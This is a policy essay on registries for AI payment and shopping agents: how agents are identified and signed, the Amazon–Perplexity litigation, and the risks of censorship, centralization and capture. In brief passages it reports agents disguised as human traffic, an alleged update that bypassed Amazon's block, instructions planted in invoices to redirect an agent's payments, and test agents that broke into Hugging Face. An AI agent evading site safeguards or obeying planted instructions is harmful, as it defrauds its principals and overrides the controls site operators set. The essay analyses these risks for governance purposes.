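Insurance requirements and spending limits apply only to agents that register, and most agents can currently do business without registering. If a national registry of payment agents removed the bakery's agent, the agent could still pay bills and place orders in at least five ordinary ways.

| Route | What the agent does | Who could still refuse |
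|---|---|---|
| Known address | Calls an address saved in its settings or printed on an invoice | The mill's server, or a company that screens the mill's traffic |
| Website in a browser | Clicks through the mill's portal as the owner would | The mill, if it can tell the agent from a person, and the bank or card network at payment |
| Private company catalogue | Finds the mill in a list that the bakery's accounting firm keeps for its clients | The catalogue's administrators, and the mill |
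| Foreign registry | Presents an entry from a country with looser rules | Any relying party that does not accept that registry |
| Open blockchain registry | Presents an entry that its owner bought for a small fee | Any relying party, since no operator can delete the entry |

Only some of these routes are used for evasion. Large companies run private catalogues for good reasons, and a bakery that has bought flour from the same mill for ten years doesn't need to look it up. A provider that registers abroad after being removed at home is more like the spammers who left .cn for other domain endings. To stop such a provider, the mill's software would need a list of the registries it accepts, much as browsers have for certificate authorities.

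In all five cases, someone other than the registry operator that removed the agent decides whether to refuse it. A registry therefore constrains agents only to the extent that relying parties require registration. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that agent identifiers are useful only if other parties recognize them, whereas tools that let a principal step in and correct its own agent help even if hardly anyone else adopts them.

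If only some services turn away unregistered agents, this can hurt honest users more than fraudsters. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 mills do so. An honest bakery that buys from one particular mill and never got round to registering its agent has a 90% chance of losing its supplier. A fraudster who sends false orders doesn't care which mills receive them and still has 1,000 to choose from. But if the fraudster used to send one false order to each mill and now sends the same 10,000 to the mills that don't check, each of those mills gets ten. That gives them more reason to start checking, so the requirement might spread quickly once it is common. Mills would first need a way to tell which visitors are agents.

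### How an agent signs a request

Websites usually recognize software by its user-agent string, a line in each request that names the program. Any program can give a false name. Sites also compare the request's IP address with lists that AI companies publish, but many agents run on rented cloud machines whose addresses belong to the cloud company.

Web Bot Auth replaces these clues with a digital signature. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft for the IETF, describes how it works. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. Suppose a company called PayHelper runs the bakery's agent.

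1. PayHelper creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed location on its domain, payhelper.example.
2. When the agent calls the mill's portal, it uses the private key to sign the mill's domain name, the time, an expiry time and a label for the key. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours.
3. The agent sends the signature in the request's headers, usually along with the address where the mill can find the public key.
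4. The mill's server, or a company such as Cloudflare that stands in front of it, gets the public key and checks that the signature matches and has not expired.
5. The server then admits or refuses the request under the mill's own rules.

Each signature covers the domain name of the site it is meant for, so a dishonest site that received one could not reuse it at the mill. The agent can also include a new random number in each signature, so that the mill can reject any signature whose number it has seen before.

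A site can ask for a signature by answering an unsigned request with "403 Forbidden" and a note of what to sign. This works well on an interface that only programs use, since the mill can require every caller to sign. On an ordinary web page, it would lock out the mill's human customers, because people's browsers don't sign their requests. Although a valid signature shows that a visitor is an agent, an unsigned visitor could be either an agent or a person.

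A valid signature doesn't show that the signer is honest, since the fraudster behind mill-invoices.example can create keys and sign requests too. The mill therefore still needs a list of signers it trusts. Meunier and Major mention a public list as one option and note that somebody would have to govern who gets on it. That list would be a registry of agent providers, and removing a provider's key would take effect at every site that used the list.

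The signature identifies PayHelper but not the bakery, because the draft forbids tying a key to a particular person. The signature may also leave out the contents of the request, so a mill that wanted proof of the amount would need a signed payment record too. Prosopo, which sells protection against bots, notes in *Web Bot Auth* (2026) that a verified agent may still do things the site does not want.

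### Who signs

Cloudflare has long kept a list of verified bots, such as crawlers that work for the company running them. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* announced a separate category, signed agents, for software that works for end users, such as an agent whose user wants a cheap flight to New York. According to Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* documentation, signatures can verify both kinds.

The announcement quotes the payments company Block along with Browserbase and Anchor Browser, which rent out remote browsers that agents can control. OpenAI's agent also signs its requests. In an example from the security company Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures*, the signature points to chatgpt.com and lasts one hour. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has added signing in preview to its browser for agents, with help from Cloudflare, Akamai and HUMAN Security,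 which all screen web traffic, according to Raman's *AWS Just Backed Signed Bot Traffic. Here's How HTTP Message Signatures Work*.

These companies join because sites that recognize an agent's signature may let it skip tests meant to catch bots. Raman, who runs Anchor Browser and so has a stake in signing, says that much of the industry still disguises its agents instead. Developers modify browsers to hide signs of automation and send traffic through home internet connections, so that an agent looks like a person at home.

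Nobody seems to have measured what share of agent traffic carries a signature. Crawlbase (2026), which sells web-crawling tools, reports that as of 18 August 2026 no IETF working group had adopted the protocol, although large gatekeepers were already checking signatures on live traffic. General figures on bots do not help much, because they count crawlers that copy pages together with agents that spend money. Automated systems made 57.4% of requests for web content in early June 2026, according to PPC Land's *US sends 53.5% of global bot traffic, Decodo analysis finds* (2026), and Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) found that 52% of crawler requests were for AI training.

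### Amazon and Perplexity

A site that recognizes an agent may still have trouble keeping it out. The main test so far involves Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet's optional assistant can shop on Amazon through the user's own account.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome in the store. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* (2025) reports that Amazon's complaint alleges Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that bypassed it. In a letter that October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately evading identification and of claiming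 broad rights to collect customers' passwords while disclaiming responsibility for their security.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop the access because Amazon had not authorized it, even if Amazon's customers had. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals put the order on hold before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). It threw the order out on 4 August.

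The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Comet runs on the user's machine and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next but never contact Amazon's servers. The judges concluded that the assistant is a tool and that the user is the one who enters Amazon's site.

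The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling and noted the court's concern that Amazon's theory could have exposed users to criminal liability. The danger is real, because if a shop could make it a crime to send an agent it had not approved, customers could break the law just by using a browser with an unapproved agent.

The ruling is narrow. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judges were assessing Amazon's chances at an early stage of the case, and they left open claims based on contract or other wrongs. They also said the answer could change if an agent had more autonomy or if its maker's servers communicated directly with the website.

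On 10 September the appeals court rejected a further request from Amazon and left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. In it, Amazon relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of having misled the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The contract claim is difficult because only the customer clearly agreed to Amazon's conditions. Amazon is unlikely to want to sue its customers, so it will probably have to show that the conditions also bind Perplexity.

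### Why an agent might hide

The evening before, Amazon had also begun to block Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. Constantin reports that Meta had refused a request to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says the details go into secure storage and that the agent cannot see them.

Muse may be in a weaker legal position than Comet. It runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), so it probably contacts Amazon without going through the user's computer. That makes it closer to the kind of agent for which the judges left open whether the hacking laws apply.

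Amazon has commercial as well as security reasons to keep agents out. TechSpot reports that Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about 10% of its revenue, and is working to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest paper bags sees no advertisements, or ignores them. Amazon has also complained that agents bypass its personalized recommendations.

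An agent's maker has a reason to register if registration brings access, but a reason to hide if it brings a ban. Perplexity refused to use the identifying string after Amazon had said that it would not admit the assistant, so the string would only have made the assistant easier to exclude. The AI AGENT Act would address this by giving registered agents a right to enter. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the bill's interface as a separate "door" for agents, where a platform can set security conditions and withdraw access. Because people would not use that door, the platform could require proof of registration from everything that came through it. An agent could still enter through the ordinary website, but its maker would have less reason to risk that if the agent had a right to use the other door.

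### Who could insist

Large platforms have the most direct power. A marketplace can see what an agent does in a customer's account and can close that account, which would hurt a bakery that relies on the marketplace for supplies. But platforms may use safety rules to exclude competitors. Left to themselves, they would probably ask agents to identify themselves and then admit the ones they like.

Payment firms can act where a website cannot tell an agent from a person. An agent has to pay to complete a purchase, and the bank that issued the card knows whose card it is. A card network could make merchants bear the loss on disputed payments from unregistered agents, which would give thousands of shops a reason to check registration without requiring them to study the subject. But an agent that types the owner's card number into an ordinary checkout page looks like the owner, so the network would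 have to detect it from signs such as unusual speed. The network also cannot prevent harm that involves no card payment, such as 500 false orders for flour on credit.

Companies that deliver or screen web traffic can apply a rule to many sites at once. Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on 1 July 2025, the same day it added Web Bot Auth to its verified bots programme, according to Crawlbase. The default affects every customer who never changes the setting. Cloudflare's *Bot vs. Human* describes a planned service, now with a waitlist, that would let site owners charge for any page, dataset, programming interface or MCP tool behind Cloudflare's network. A gateway that can block agents for not paying could also block them for not being registered. The payments would be in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies pegged to a currency such as the dollar, so they could bypass card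 networks and any checks those networks impose.

Hosting companies could require customers to register any agents they run on the companies' machines. The companies know who pays for each machine and can switch it off. The requirement would miss an agent running on its owner's laptop, and customers could avoid it by moving to a host in another country.

The makers of agent software can influence which services agents call. If the host program on the owner's laptop came with a list of registered payment services, and she never added to it, her agent would not find the fake mill portal. The fraudster would have to persuade her to enter its address by hand, and the program could then show a warning. This is probably the cheapest protection against false services, because a handful of popular programs could cover a large share of users. But a strict list would keep out the real mill until it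 registered, so makers would be wise to start with warnings and block only services that a registry had removed.

The five groups cover different gaps. If the bakery's agent avoided a platform's check by using an ordinary web page, it would still have to pay, and if it paid in stablecoins, a screening company might stop it at the mill's server. But none of the groups has a clear duty to check today, and each might wait for the others to bear the cost of starting.

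### Whom a registry can reach

Courts can reach lawful companies even when they resist. Perplexity and Meta have known addresses, investors and business partners, and a court order would bind them. Their dispute with Amazon is over the terms of access. If a register offered access on fair terms, they would probably join it. They would then want to avoid removal, because their customers expect their agents to work in the big shops.

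Careless operators may gain the most from a registry. Suppose a developer builds an ordering agent for a bakery, moves to another job, and leaves the agent running. A fault then makes it order flour every hour. The developer means no harm and would switch it off after one phone call, but without a registry the mill doesn't know whom to call. When Denmark's domain registry contacted holders whose names were being misused, the misuse usually stopped soon. But a developer who forgets to switch off an agent may also have forgotten to register it. Hosting companies and agent software could solve this by registering agents automatically at launch, under the name on the customer's account.

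Fraudsters will not register under their own names. They can use the ordinary web page, hide behind home internet connections, or pay somebody else to register for them. If enough relying parties require registration, stealing a registered agent's identity also becomes worthwhile. A thief who copied PayHelper's private key could send requests that passed every check until PayHelper noticed and replaced the key. Meunier and Major advise operators to stop using a stolen key at once and tell the affected sites, but this limits the damage only after somebody discovers the theft. A fraudster could also trick the registered agent into paying the wrong account by planting instructions in an invoice, without stealing the key.

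Registration also does nothing about agents that their developer has not released, such as the OpenAI test agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

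## What are the risks of censorship, centralization and capture?

If card networks, marketplaces and hosting companies all required registration, losing it would hurt the fraudster behind mill-invoices.example, but it would do just as much harm to an honest bakery that the registry operator removed by mistake or under political pressure. Everyone would also depend on the operator to stay online, protect its keys and charge a fair price, and on whoever wrote its rules.

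### A phone call instead of a court case

Censorship here means removing an agent or service from a registry because someone influential dislikes something lawful it does. For example, a shop might legally sell hunting ammunition and take orders from customers' agents. An official who wanted to close the shop would have to persuade a court, and would probably fail. But persuading a registry operator to remove it could take one phone call, because the operator earns perhaps $20 a year from the shop and has little reason to quarrel with the official.

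The owner might not find out for weeks, because the shop's website would still work for people while agents that search the registry bought elsewhere. If the owner asked for an explanation, the operator could cite its terms of service without mentioning the phone call.

US bank regulators have used this kind of pressure. In the summer of 2011 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) published a list of merchant types that it associated with high risk, including payday lenders, pawnbrokers, and sellers of guns and tobacco. In November 2012 lawyers at the Justice Department proposed Operation Choke Point, which targeted consumer fraud by pursuing the banks and payment processors that gave fraudulent merchants access to people's accounts. The department issued 60 subpoenas between February and August 2013, 20 of them to banks that the FDIC supervised.

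The House Oversight Committee's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's (FDIC) Involvement in 'Operation Choke Point'* (2014) concluded that the FDIC meant its list to influence banks, and that its policymakers discussed how to make sure bank officials would "get the message". The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *The FDIC's Role in Operation Choke Point* (2015), however, found no evidence that the agency used the list to target banks. At the 23 banks it reviewed, it found that FDIC staff had pressed banks to drop only one type of listed merchant, payday lenders. The staff used "moral suasion", an informal push that comes before any enforcement. The agency also wrote to two banks to discourage them from processing payments for payday lenders, mainly because of the risk to the banks' reputations.

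A Justice Department review cleared the department's own lawyers of misconduct, according to JD Supra. But American Banker's *FDIC Still Facing Heat Despite Efforts to Calm Choke Point Waters* reports that internal emails show Justice officials did not see it as their problem if lawful payday lenders lost their bank accounts.

On this evidence, the operation was smaller than its reputation suggests. But the 23 banks were not a statistical sample, and the FDIC kept no central record of its letters about payment processing, so the inspectors could not establish how often staff had written them. Some bank executives believed that the FDIC disapproved of the listed merchants, and a bank that wants to please its supervisor may drop such customers without being ordered to.

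The same inspectors described a harsher case that did not involve the list. Three banks offered loans against customers' expected tax refunds, and the FDIC wanted them to stop. When persuasion failed, it sent hundreds of examiners on unannounced visits to 250 tax preparers in 36 states to build a case against one of the banks. By April 2012 all three had given up the loans, though no formal rule prohibited them. The FDIC had drafted a policy explaining its objections in 2010 but never finalized it.

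### When pressure on intermediaries is defensible

The economist James Broughel does not think Operation Choke Point discredits enforcement through intermediaries. He is responding to an essay by Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson about "untethered" agents, whose actions nobody can trace to an accountable person. Cowen and Pearson want such agents to hold capital they could lose by behaving badly. Since nobody can order an untethered agent to do anything, the duty would fall on the companies that sell it computing power or move its money, and they would be liable if they dealt with an unregistered agent.

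Broughel argues that when an agent has no owner to fine and no office to raid, the intermediary may be the only party the law can reach. He thinks the regulators in Operation Choke Point chose the wrong targets. They went after lawful but politically unpopular businesses, and used bank supervision because no statute would have let them act directly. A defensible rule would be set openly in law and target conduct that nobody defends.

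This would protect the ammunition shop, since no statute forbids its sales. It would help less where people disagree about whether conduct is harmful, which is where censorship is most likely.

A public law can also use too blunt a tool, such as the domain takedowns in EU financial laws. Writing on CircleID, Michaela Nakayama Shapiro of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 imagines the *New York Times* losing its domain over one disputed article, which would also take its recipes and election coverage offline. She adds that the companies with this power are nearly invisible to the public, unlike social media platforms. An agent registry could be more precise. The Agent Name Service (ANS) gives every agent its own entry, so an authority could revoke one of a company's agents without affecting the others.

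### Ukraine's request to ICANN

Mykhailo Fedorov (2022), Ukraine's minister of digital transformation, wrote to ICANN on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion. He asked it to revoke the Russian domain endings .ru, .рф and .su, arrange the revocation of certificates issued under them, and shut down the DNS root servers in Russia, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine's request to cut Russia off*. Revoking the endings would have cut off Russian hospitals and critics of the war along with the government.

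ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused Ukraine's request within days. Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine's Big Ask* quotes him saying that ICANN has "no sanction-levying authority". For country-code domains, ICANN mostly validates requests that come from within the country, according to Olive's *Reply to the Deputy Prime Minister, Minister of Digital Transformation of Ukraine* (2022), an ICANN executive's note to the ICANN community.

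ICANN could refuse much more easily because it lacked the power to comply. An agent registry that could remove anyone for "harmful conduct" would have to debate whether a whole country's agents were harmful, with governments on both sides. Private companies had no such limits, and in 2022 GoDaddy, Namecheap and other registrars announced what amounted to commercial sanctions against Russia (Murphy, 2022). Some current and former ICANN directors were among 36 technology-policy veterans who supported a block-list of sanctioned domains for use in humanitarian crises.

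### Notice, appeal and a log of removals

Shapiro wants ICANN to give people whose domains are suspended a clear way to challenge the decision. A registry of agents would need at least that, plus notice and written reasons. But notice before removal would give a fraudster time to empty victims' accounts, so for dangerous services the registry's operator would do better to suspend first and explain within a day.

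Appeals are affordable. The example registry, with a million entries at $20 a year, removed 4,275 harmful services and 498 innocent ones after review. If all the innocent services and a fifth of the harmful ones (855) appealed, and each appeal took three hours at $50 an hour, the 1,353 appeals would cost about $203,000, or 1% of the registry's income. If the appeal panel corrected 90% of the mistakes, about 50 innocent services would stay shut out. If it also wrongly restored 5% of the harmful services that appealed, about 43 would return. The panel would need to be independent of the staff who made the original decisions, or it would probably repeat their errors.

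A public log of removals would let outsiders look for patterns, such as a sudden run of removals among gun shops. theCUBE Research's *The Agent Economy Is Building Itself a Credit Bureau* proposes an append-only record of every downgrade. Its author writes on behalf of a company that offers such records, but the idea is sound. The ANS design by Courtney and colleagues already logs revocations. It uses the same type of event whether a supplier retires an agent or an authority revokes it, so the log would also have to state the reason.

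The log of removals should also state who asked for each one. After criticism, the FDIC adopted a policy of documenting cases in which its staff recommend or require that a bank close an account. It also barred staff from ending accounts solely because of a risk to the bank's reputation. A registry operator could log every government request in the same way. An entry could tip off the target of a criminal investigation, so the log would need a way to hold some entries back until a fixed date. A log of removals could also harm people whom the operator had wrongly accused, although pseudonymous identifiers would help.

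### Why users gather on one registry

A mill would rather check a single registry than ten and would choose the one that lists most of its customers' agents. An agent's provider would choose the registry that most mills check. Each choice makes the leading registry more attractive, even if its rivals are cheaper or better run.

Open technical standards don't prevent centralization. Anyone can run an email server, yet Broughel notes that a handful of providers now handle most inboxes. Their filters became the main defence against spam, and in practice these providers decide whose mail arrives. Registries for agents could concentrate faster because some already have large distributors. theCUBE Research describes Experian's Agent Trust, launched in April 2026, which ties agents to verified consumers and scores the agents' behaviour. Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly, which screen traffic for many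 websites, have joined the scheme. A merchant could end up relying on Experian's registry because its web host turned it on.

When one company serves so many sites, a fault in its systems can disrupt many of them at once. On 18 November 2025 a file used by Cloudflare's bot-detection system doubled in size, and the software that read it crashed across the company's network. Many websites, including ChatGPT and X, were unreachable or faulty for about three hours.

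If the registry went down, the mill's software would either refuse every agent or admit every agent. Refusing them all would stop honest trade, and admitting them all would give fraudsters a reason to attack the registry first. The ANS draft reduces the problem because callers can verify a signed receipt without contacting the log. Connections between agents would keep working while the registration authority was down, though nobody could register a new version. The draft sets a target of 99.9% uptime for the authority, which allows nearly nine hours of downtime a year.

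A stolen signing key would be worse than an outage because the system would still seem to work. Courtney and colleagues write that if the key that signs the ANS log is compromised, every record in the log becomes untrustworthy. But the copies of the log's root hash on a public ledger would confine the damage to new records. If the operators of the authority and the log colluded, the other components might not detect it, so their draft relies mainly on those copies and on having different organizations run the authority and the log.

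Price is another risk. theCUBE Research warns that companies' agents will depend on registries that charge per query and that the companies cannot leave. At one cent per lookup, a mill that receives 10,000 agent requests a day would pay $36,500 a year. theCUBE Research recommends credentials that the agent carries and the mill checks itself, without querying the registry or paying a fee. But a credential checked only this way works until it expires, so if it lasts 24 hours, an agent that the operator removes at nine in the morning can keep ordering until the next day.

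### Many registries and the laxest one

One remedy is federation, in which several operators register agents under common technical rules and those who rely on the registries accept entries from any of them. When the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, took on ANS, it promoted the service partly as a way to identify agents without proprietary registries or central control. An executive at Infoblox, a DNS company that backs the project, described it as having "no gatekeeper".

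Federation would let a mill keep trading if one operator failed, a provider move if its fees doubled, and an ammunition shop that lost its entry in one country apply in another. It would also help with scale. Bladel (2026), in *ANS*, a GoDaddy presentation to the domain industry, estimated that there would be more than a billion agents on the internet by 2030. The ANS draft sets a capacity target of 1,000 registrations an hour for an authority, and at that rate a single authority would need about 114 years to register a billion agents. Many agents will never need their own entry, but under ANS each change to a registered agent's software requires a new entry.

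The weakness of having several operators is that applicants can choose the laxest one. Suppose each operator rejects 90% of fraudsters and 5% of honest applicants, and that everyone who is rejected tries the next operator.

| Authorities that mills accept | Fraudsters who get in somewhere | Honest applicants shut out everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 19% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 65% | Almost none |

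The figures are calculated as if the authorities decided independently. Real authorities would share some methods and mistakes, so both effects would be weaker. But a second authority helps both groups because it gives another chance to anyone the first has refused. If the authorities shared a list of everyone they had refused, both the fraudsters and the ammunition shop would lose that chance.

Federation can also create more keys worth stealing. If mills accept certificates from ten authorities, a thief who breaks into any one of them can impersonate somebody, which is how the attack on DigiNotar worked. The ANS draft reserves a field in an agent's DNS records to name the agent's authority, so a mill could reject certificates for that agent from the other nine.

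To keep standards up, somebody, such as the standards body that Courtney and colleagues envisage, has to be able to expel lax authorities. Whoever keeps the list of accepted authorities would then become the central point, but they would handle dozens of authorities instead of millions of agents, and outsiders could follow their decisions more easily.

### The attempted sale of .org

Capture is when a body set up to serve the public starts serving someone else, such as the firms it oversees or a new owner. The attempted sale of the .org registry shows how this can happen without anyone breaking a rule.

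The Public Interest Registry, a nonprofit created by the Internet Society, had run .org since 2003. By 2019 there were about ten million .org names, many of them belonging to charities. In June 2019 ICANN renewed the registry's contract and removed the 10% limit on yearly price rises. Nearly all of the thousands of public comments had opposed the change. In November the Internet Society announced that it would sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm. The price was $1.135 billion. A former chief executive of ICANN was advising the buyer.

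The owners of .org names had little leverage, because a charity that has printed its web address on everything for fifteen years will pay much more before it moves. Ethos offered to limit price increases to an average of 10% a year for eight years, which would have allowed a $10 price to rise to about $21. It also proposed a stewardship council that could veto certain changes to policies on censorship and personal data.

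Supporters of the deal could point out that the Internet Society would gain a large endowment for its work on internet access. Opponents doubted that a council would restrain an owner that had to repay debt. In April 2020 California's attorney general, who oversees ICANN as a California nonprofit, urged ICANN to reject the deal. Its board did so on 30 April, citing the change from a public-interest body to a for-profit one with $360 million in debt.

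ICANN could stop the sale only because its contract with the registry required its consent to a change of control. Agent registries would need the same kind of clause, held by a body that the registry does not fund. This would make a commercial registry harder to finance, because investors pay less for something they may not be able to sell. *Why .agent*, written for Agent Community's bid to run the .agent domain ending, similarly argues that governance depends on structure rather than goodwill.

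### GoDaddy's several roles

GoDaddy holds more positions around ANS than any other company.

| Role | What it controls or stands to gain |
|---|---|
| Domain registrar, the world's largest according to an announcement by LegalZoom | Sells domains, and every ANS registration needs one |
| Technical operator for top-level domains | Could run the systems behind new endings, including ones for agents |
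| Certificate authority | Signs server certificates for registrants who don't bring their own |
| Operator of an ANS registry and its log | Decides on entry and removal, and keeps the evidence |
| Co-author of the draft and backer of the project | Helps to write the rules for all of the above |

These roles give GoDaddy several ways to favour itself. According to GoDaddy's developer documentation, its registry automatically validates domains bought from GoDaddy, while other customers must add a DNS record to prove control. This is a reasonable convenience, because GoDaddy already manages its own customers' DNS records, but it also gives developers in a hurry a reason to buy their domains there. A more serious conflict could arise if the registry had to consider removing the agents of one of GoDaddy's large domain customers.

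The company's financial interest is clear in Bladel's presentation, which compares the billion expected agents with about 350 million registered domains. The comparison overstates the potential market a little, since a company can register a hundred agents under subdomains of a name it already owns. Bladel asked the registries and registrars in the audience to adopt ANS and to promote it at ICANN and the IETF. He warned that the alternative was "closed gardens" run by two or three companies, with fees like those of app stores.

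Sine (2026), GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, also argues in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* that without a shared standard, each company's agents would work best with its own preferred merchants and payment firms. This is a good argument for an open standard, but it doesn't show that a domain seller should run the main registry. Sine writes that ANS lets businesses verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version, which the draft's checks cannot yet prove.

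GoDaddy has given up some control of ANS. It had the system running months before the Linux Foundation became involved, according to It's FOSS. The Linux Foundation took in the project on 10 November 2026, and a technical steering committee now governs the specification. Eleven organizations support ANS, and four of the draft's five authors work outside GoDaddy. Anyone may set up a competing registry. Identity Digital, another domain company, developed a rival scheme for identifying agents that is now in a spin-off called Known, according to CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name*.

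But the steering committee governs only the specification. GoDaddy still owns its registry and the records in it. Courtney and colleagues leave fees and dispute resolution to a later white paper. Until someone writes those rules, GoDaddy can presumably set its own prices and sell the registry to anyone, without the kind of consent that ICANN withheld for the proposed sale of the .org registry.

### Rules that only large firms can afford

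Large firms can capture a registry they don't own by writing its entry rules. Suppose the rules require a $30,000 security audit every year. The audit costs three cents per customer for a provider with a million customers and $100 per customer for one with 300. A volunteer who publishes an open-source agent has no customers to charge. This can happen without any intent to exclude rivals, because a large provider's staff have time to attend standards meetings and will naturally propose checks that their own company already passes.

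Membership fees can have a similar effect. The Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that hosts the Model Context Protocol, appointed a technical committee with one representative from each of its eight Platinum members. The committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* lists staff from Amazon's cloud division, Google and OpenAI. GoDaddy joined at the lower Gold level in 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026). Companies that pay for shared work can fairly expect a say in it. Anyone can copy the projects' open code, but a popular registry is harder to copy because its value depends on who uses it.

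The phishing study by Nosyk and colleagues found far fewer malicious domains where registration required proof of identity or a local presence, so dropping every strict requirement to help small developers would also help criminals. A better approach is to match the requirements to what an agent may do. An agent that can spend up to $500 a month might need only a verified owner, and one that can spend $1 million might need the audit. The operator would have to apply the limit to each owner rather than each agent, or a fraudster could register 2,000 small agents in place of one large one.

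### Who sets the rules, who registers and who audits

Capture is harder if one body writes the entry rules, competing companies register agents under them, and outside auditors check those companies. An auditor would then have a chance to notice if a registry loosened a rule for a large customer. theCUBE Research similarly proposes that whoever supplies the evidence about an agent should not also judge it. It applies this principle to companies that issue an agent's token, keep the registry, calculate the score and sell the lookup.

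Outside review has already been useful with ANS. CircleID reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found in June 2026 that the project's reference software used mock cryptography for demonstration. This is acceptable in a prototype, but a developer who copied the code into a live system would have had no real protection. A registry is unlikely to publicize that kind of finding itself.

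An auditor hired by the registry it audits may lose the contract if it finds fault. The usual fix is for every registry to pay into a common fund. A neutral body then assigns auditors at random and pays them a fixed fee from the fund. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested this on 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, along with spot checks on the auditors' work. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants cut their pollution. But an auditor chosen at random might know little about agents, and a fixed fee gives auditors no reason to do more than the minimum.

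Separation also has drawbacks. If a bakery's agent disappears from the registry, each of the four organizations involved may say that another is responsible. Decisions take longer too. A single company that runs everything can block a new kind of attack the same afternoon, while a standards committee may need months to change a rule.

### What grows as the registry gets stronger

A registry can do harm even if few mills check it. Suppose only 10% do. A fraudster whom the operator removes can still send false orders to the other 90%. The 498 innocent services that the operator removed by mistake lose perhaps a tenth of the business that agents would bring them, as much in total as if about 50 of them had lost all of it. If 90% of mills check, the innocent services lose the equivalent of about 450 services' business, but the fraudster also has few mills left to target. Wrongful losses therefore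 grow steadily as more mills check the registry, while most of the protection comes only when nearly all of them do, so a half-adopted registry may offer the worst balance of harm and protection.

Several other risks grow with the protection a registry provides. A government has more reason to pressure the operator if removal from the registry shuts a business out of most markets, and a thief has more use for the operator's signing key. The registry would also sell for more. Ethos was willing to pay more than $100 per .org name because the names' owners could not easily leave.

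A registry need not become more secretive as more parties rely on it, since a log of removals costs about the same whether ten parties check the registry or ten million. Its outages need not become more damaging either, as long as those parties can verify credentials without a live connection.

Some designs avoid one of the risks completely but have other weaknesses. On ERC-8004's blockchain registry, nobody can delete an agent, whether for political reasons or for fraud. A registry that only records who owns an agent, and cannot remove agents, cannot shut out the ammunition shop. But it could expose the shop's customers if the police or a hacker obtained its records, and it would help only after harm had occurred. A government registry might offer a hearing and an appeal to a court, but its staff would answer to politicians who might want the shop gone.

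Narrow grounds for removal would work better than any of these. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* states that ANS establishes identity and that applications still decide what a peer may do. A registry built on that principle could remove an entry for false identity, a lapsed requirement or a court ruling, and leave every other judgment to the mills. If an official phoned to request a removal, operators would have a simple answer, much as ICANN had for Ukraine. The drawback is that new kinds of harm would fall outside the list of grounds until somebody changed it, just as an agent that overspends its owner's budget falls outside ICANN's five categories of abuse today.
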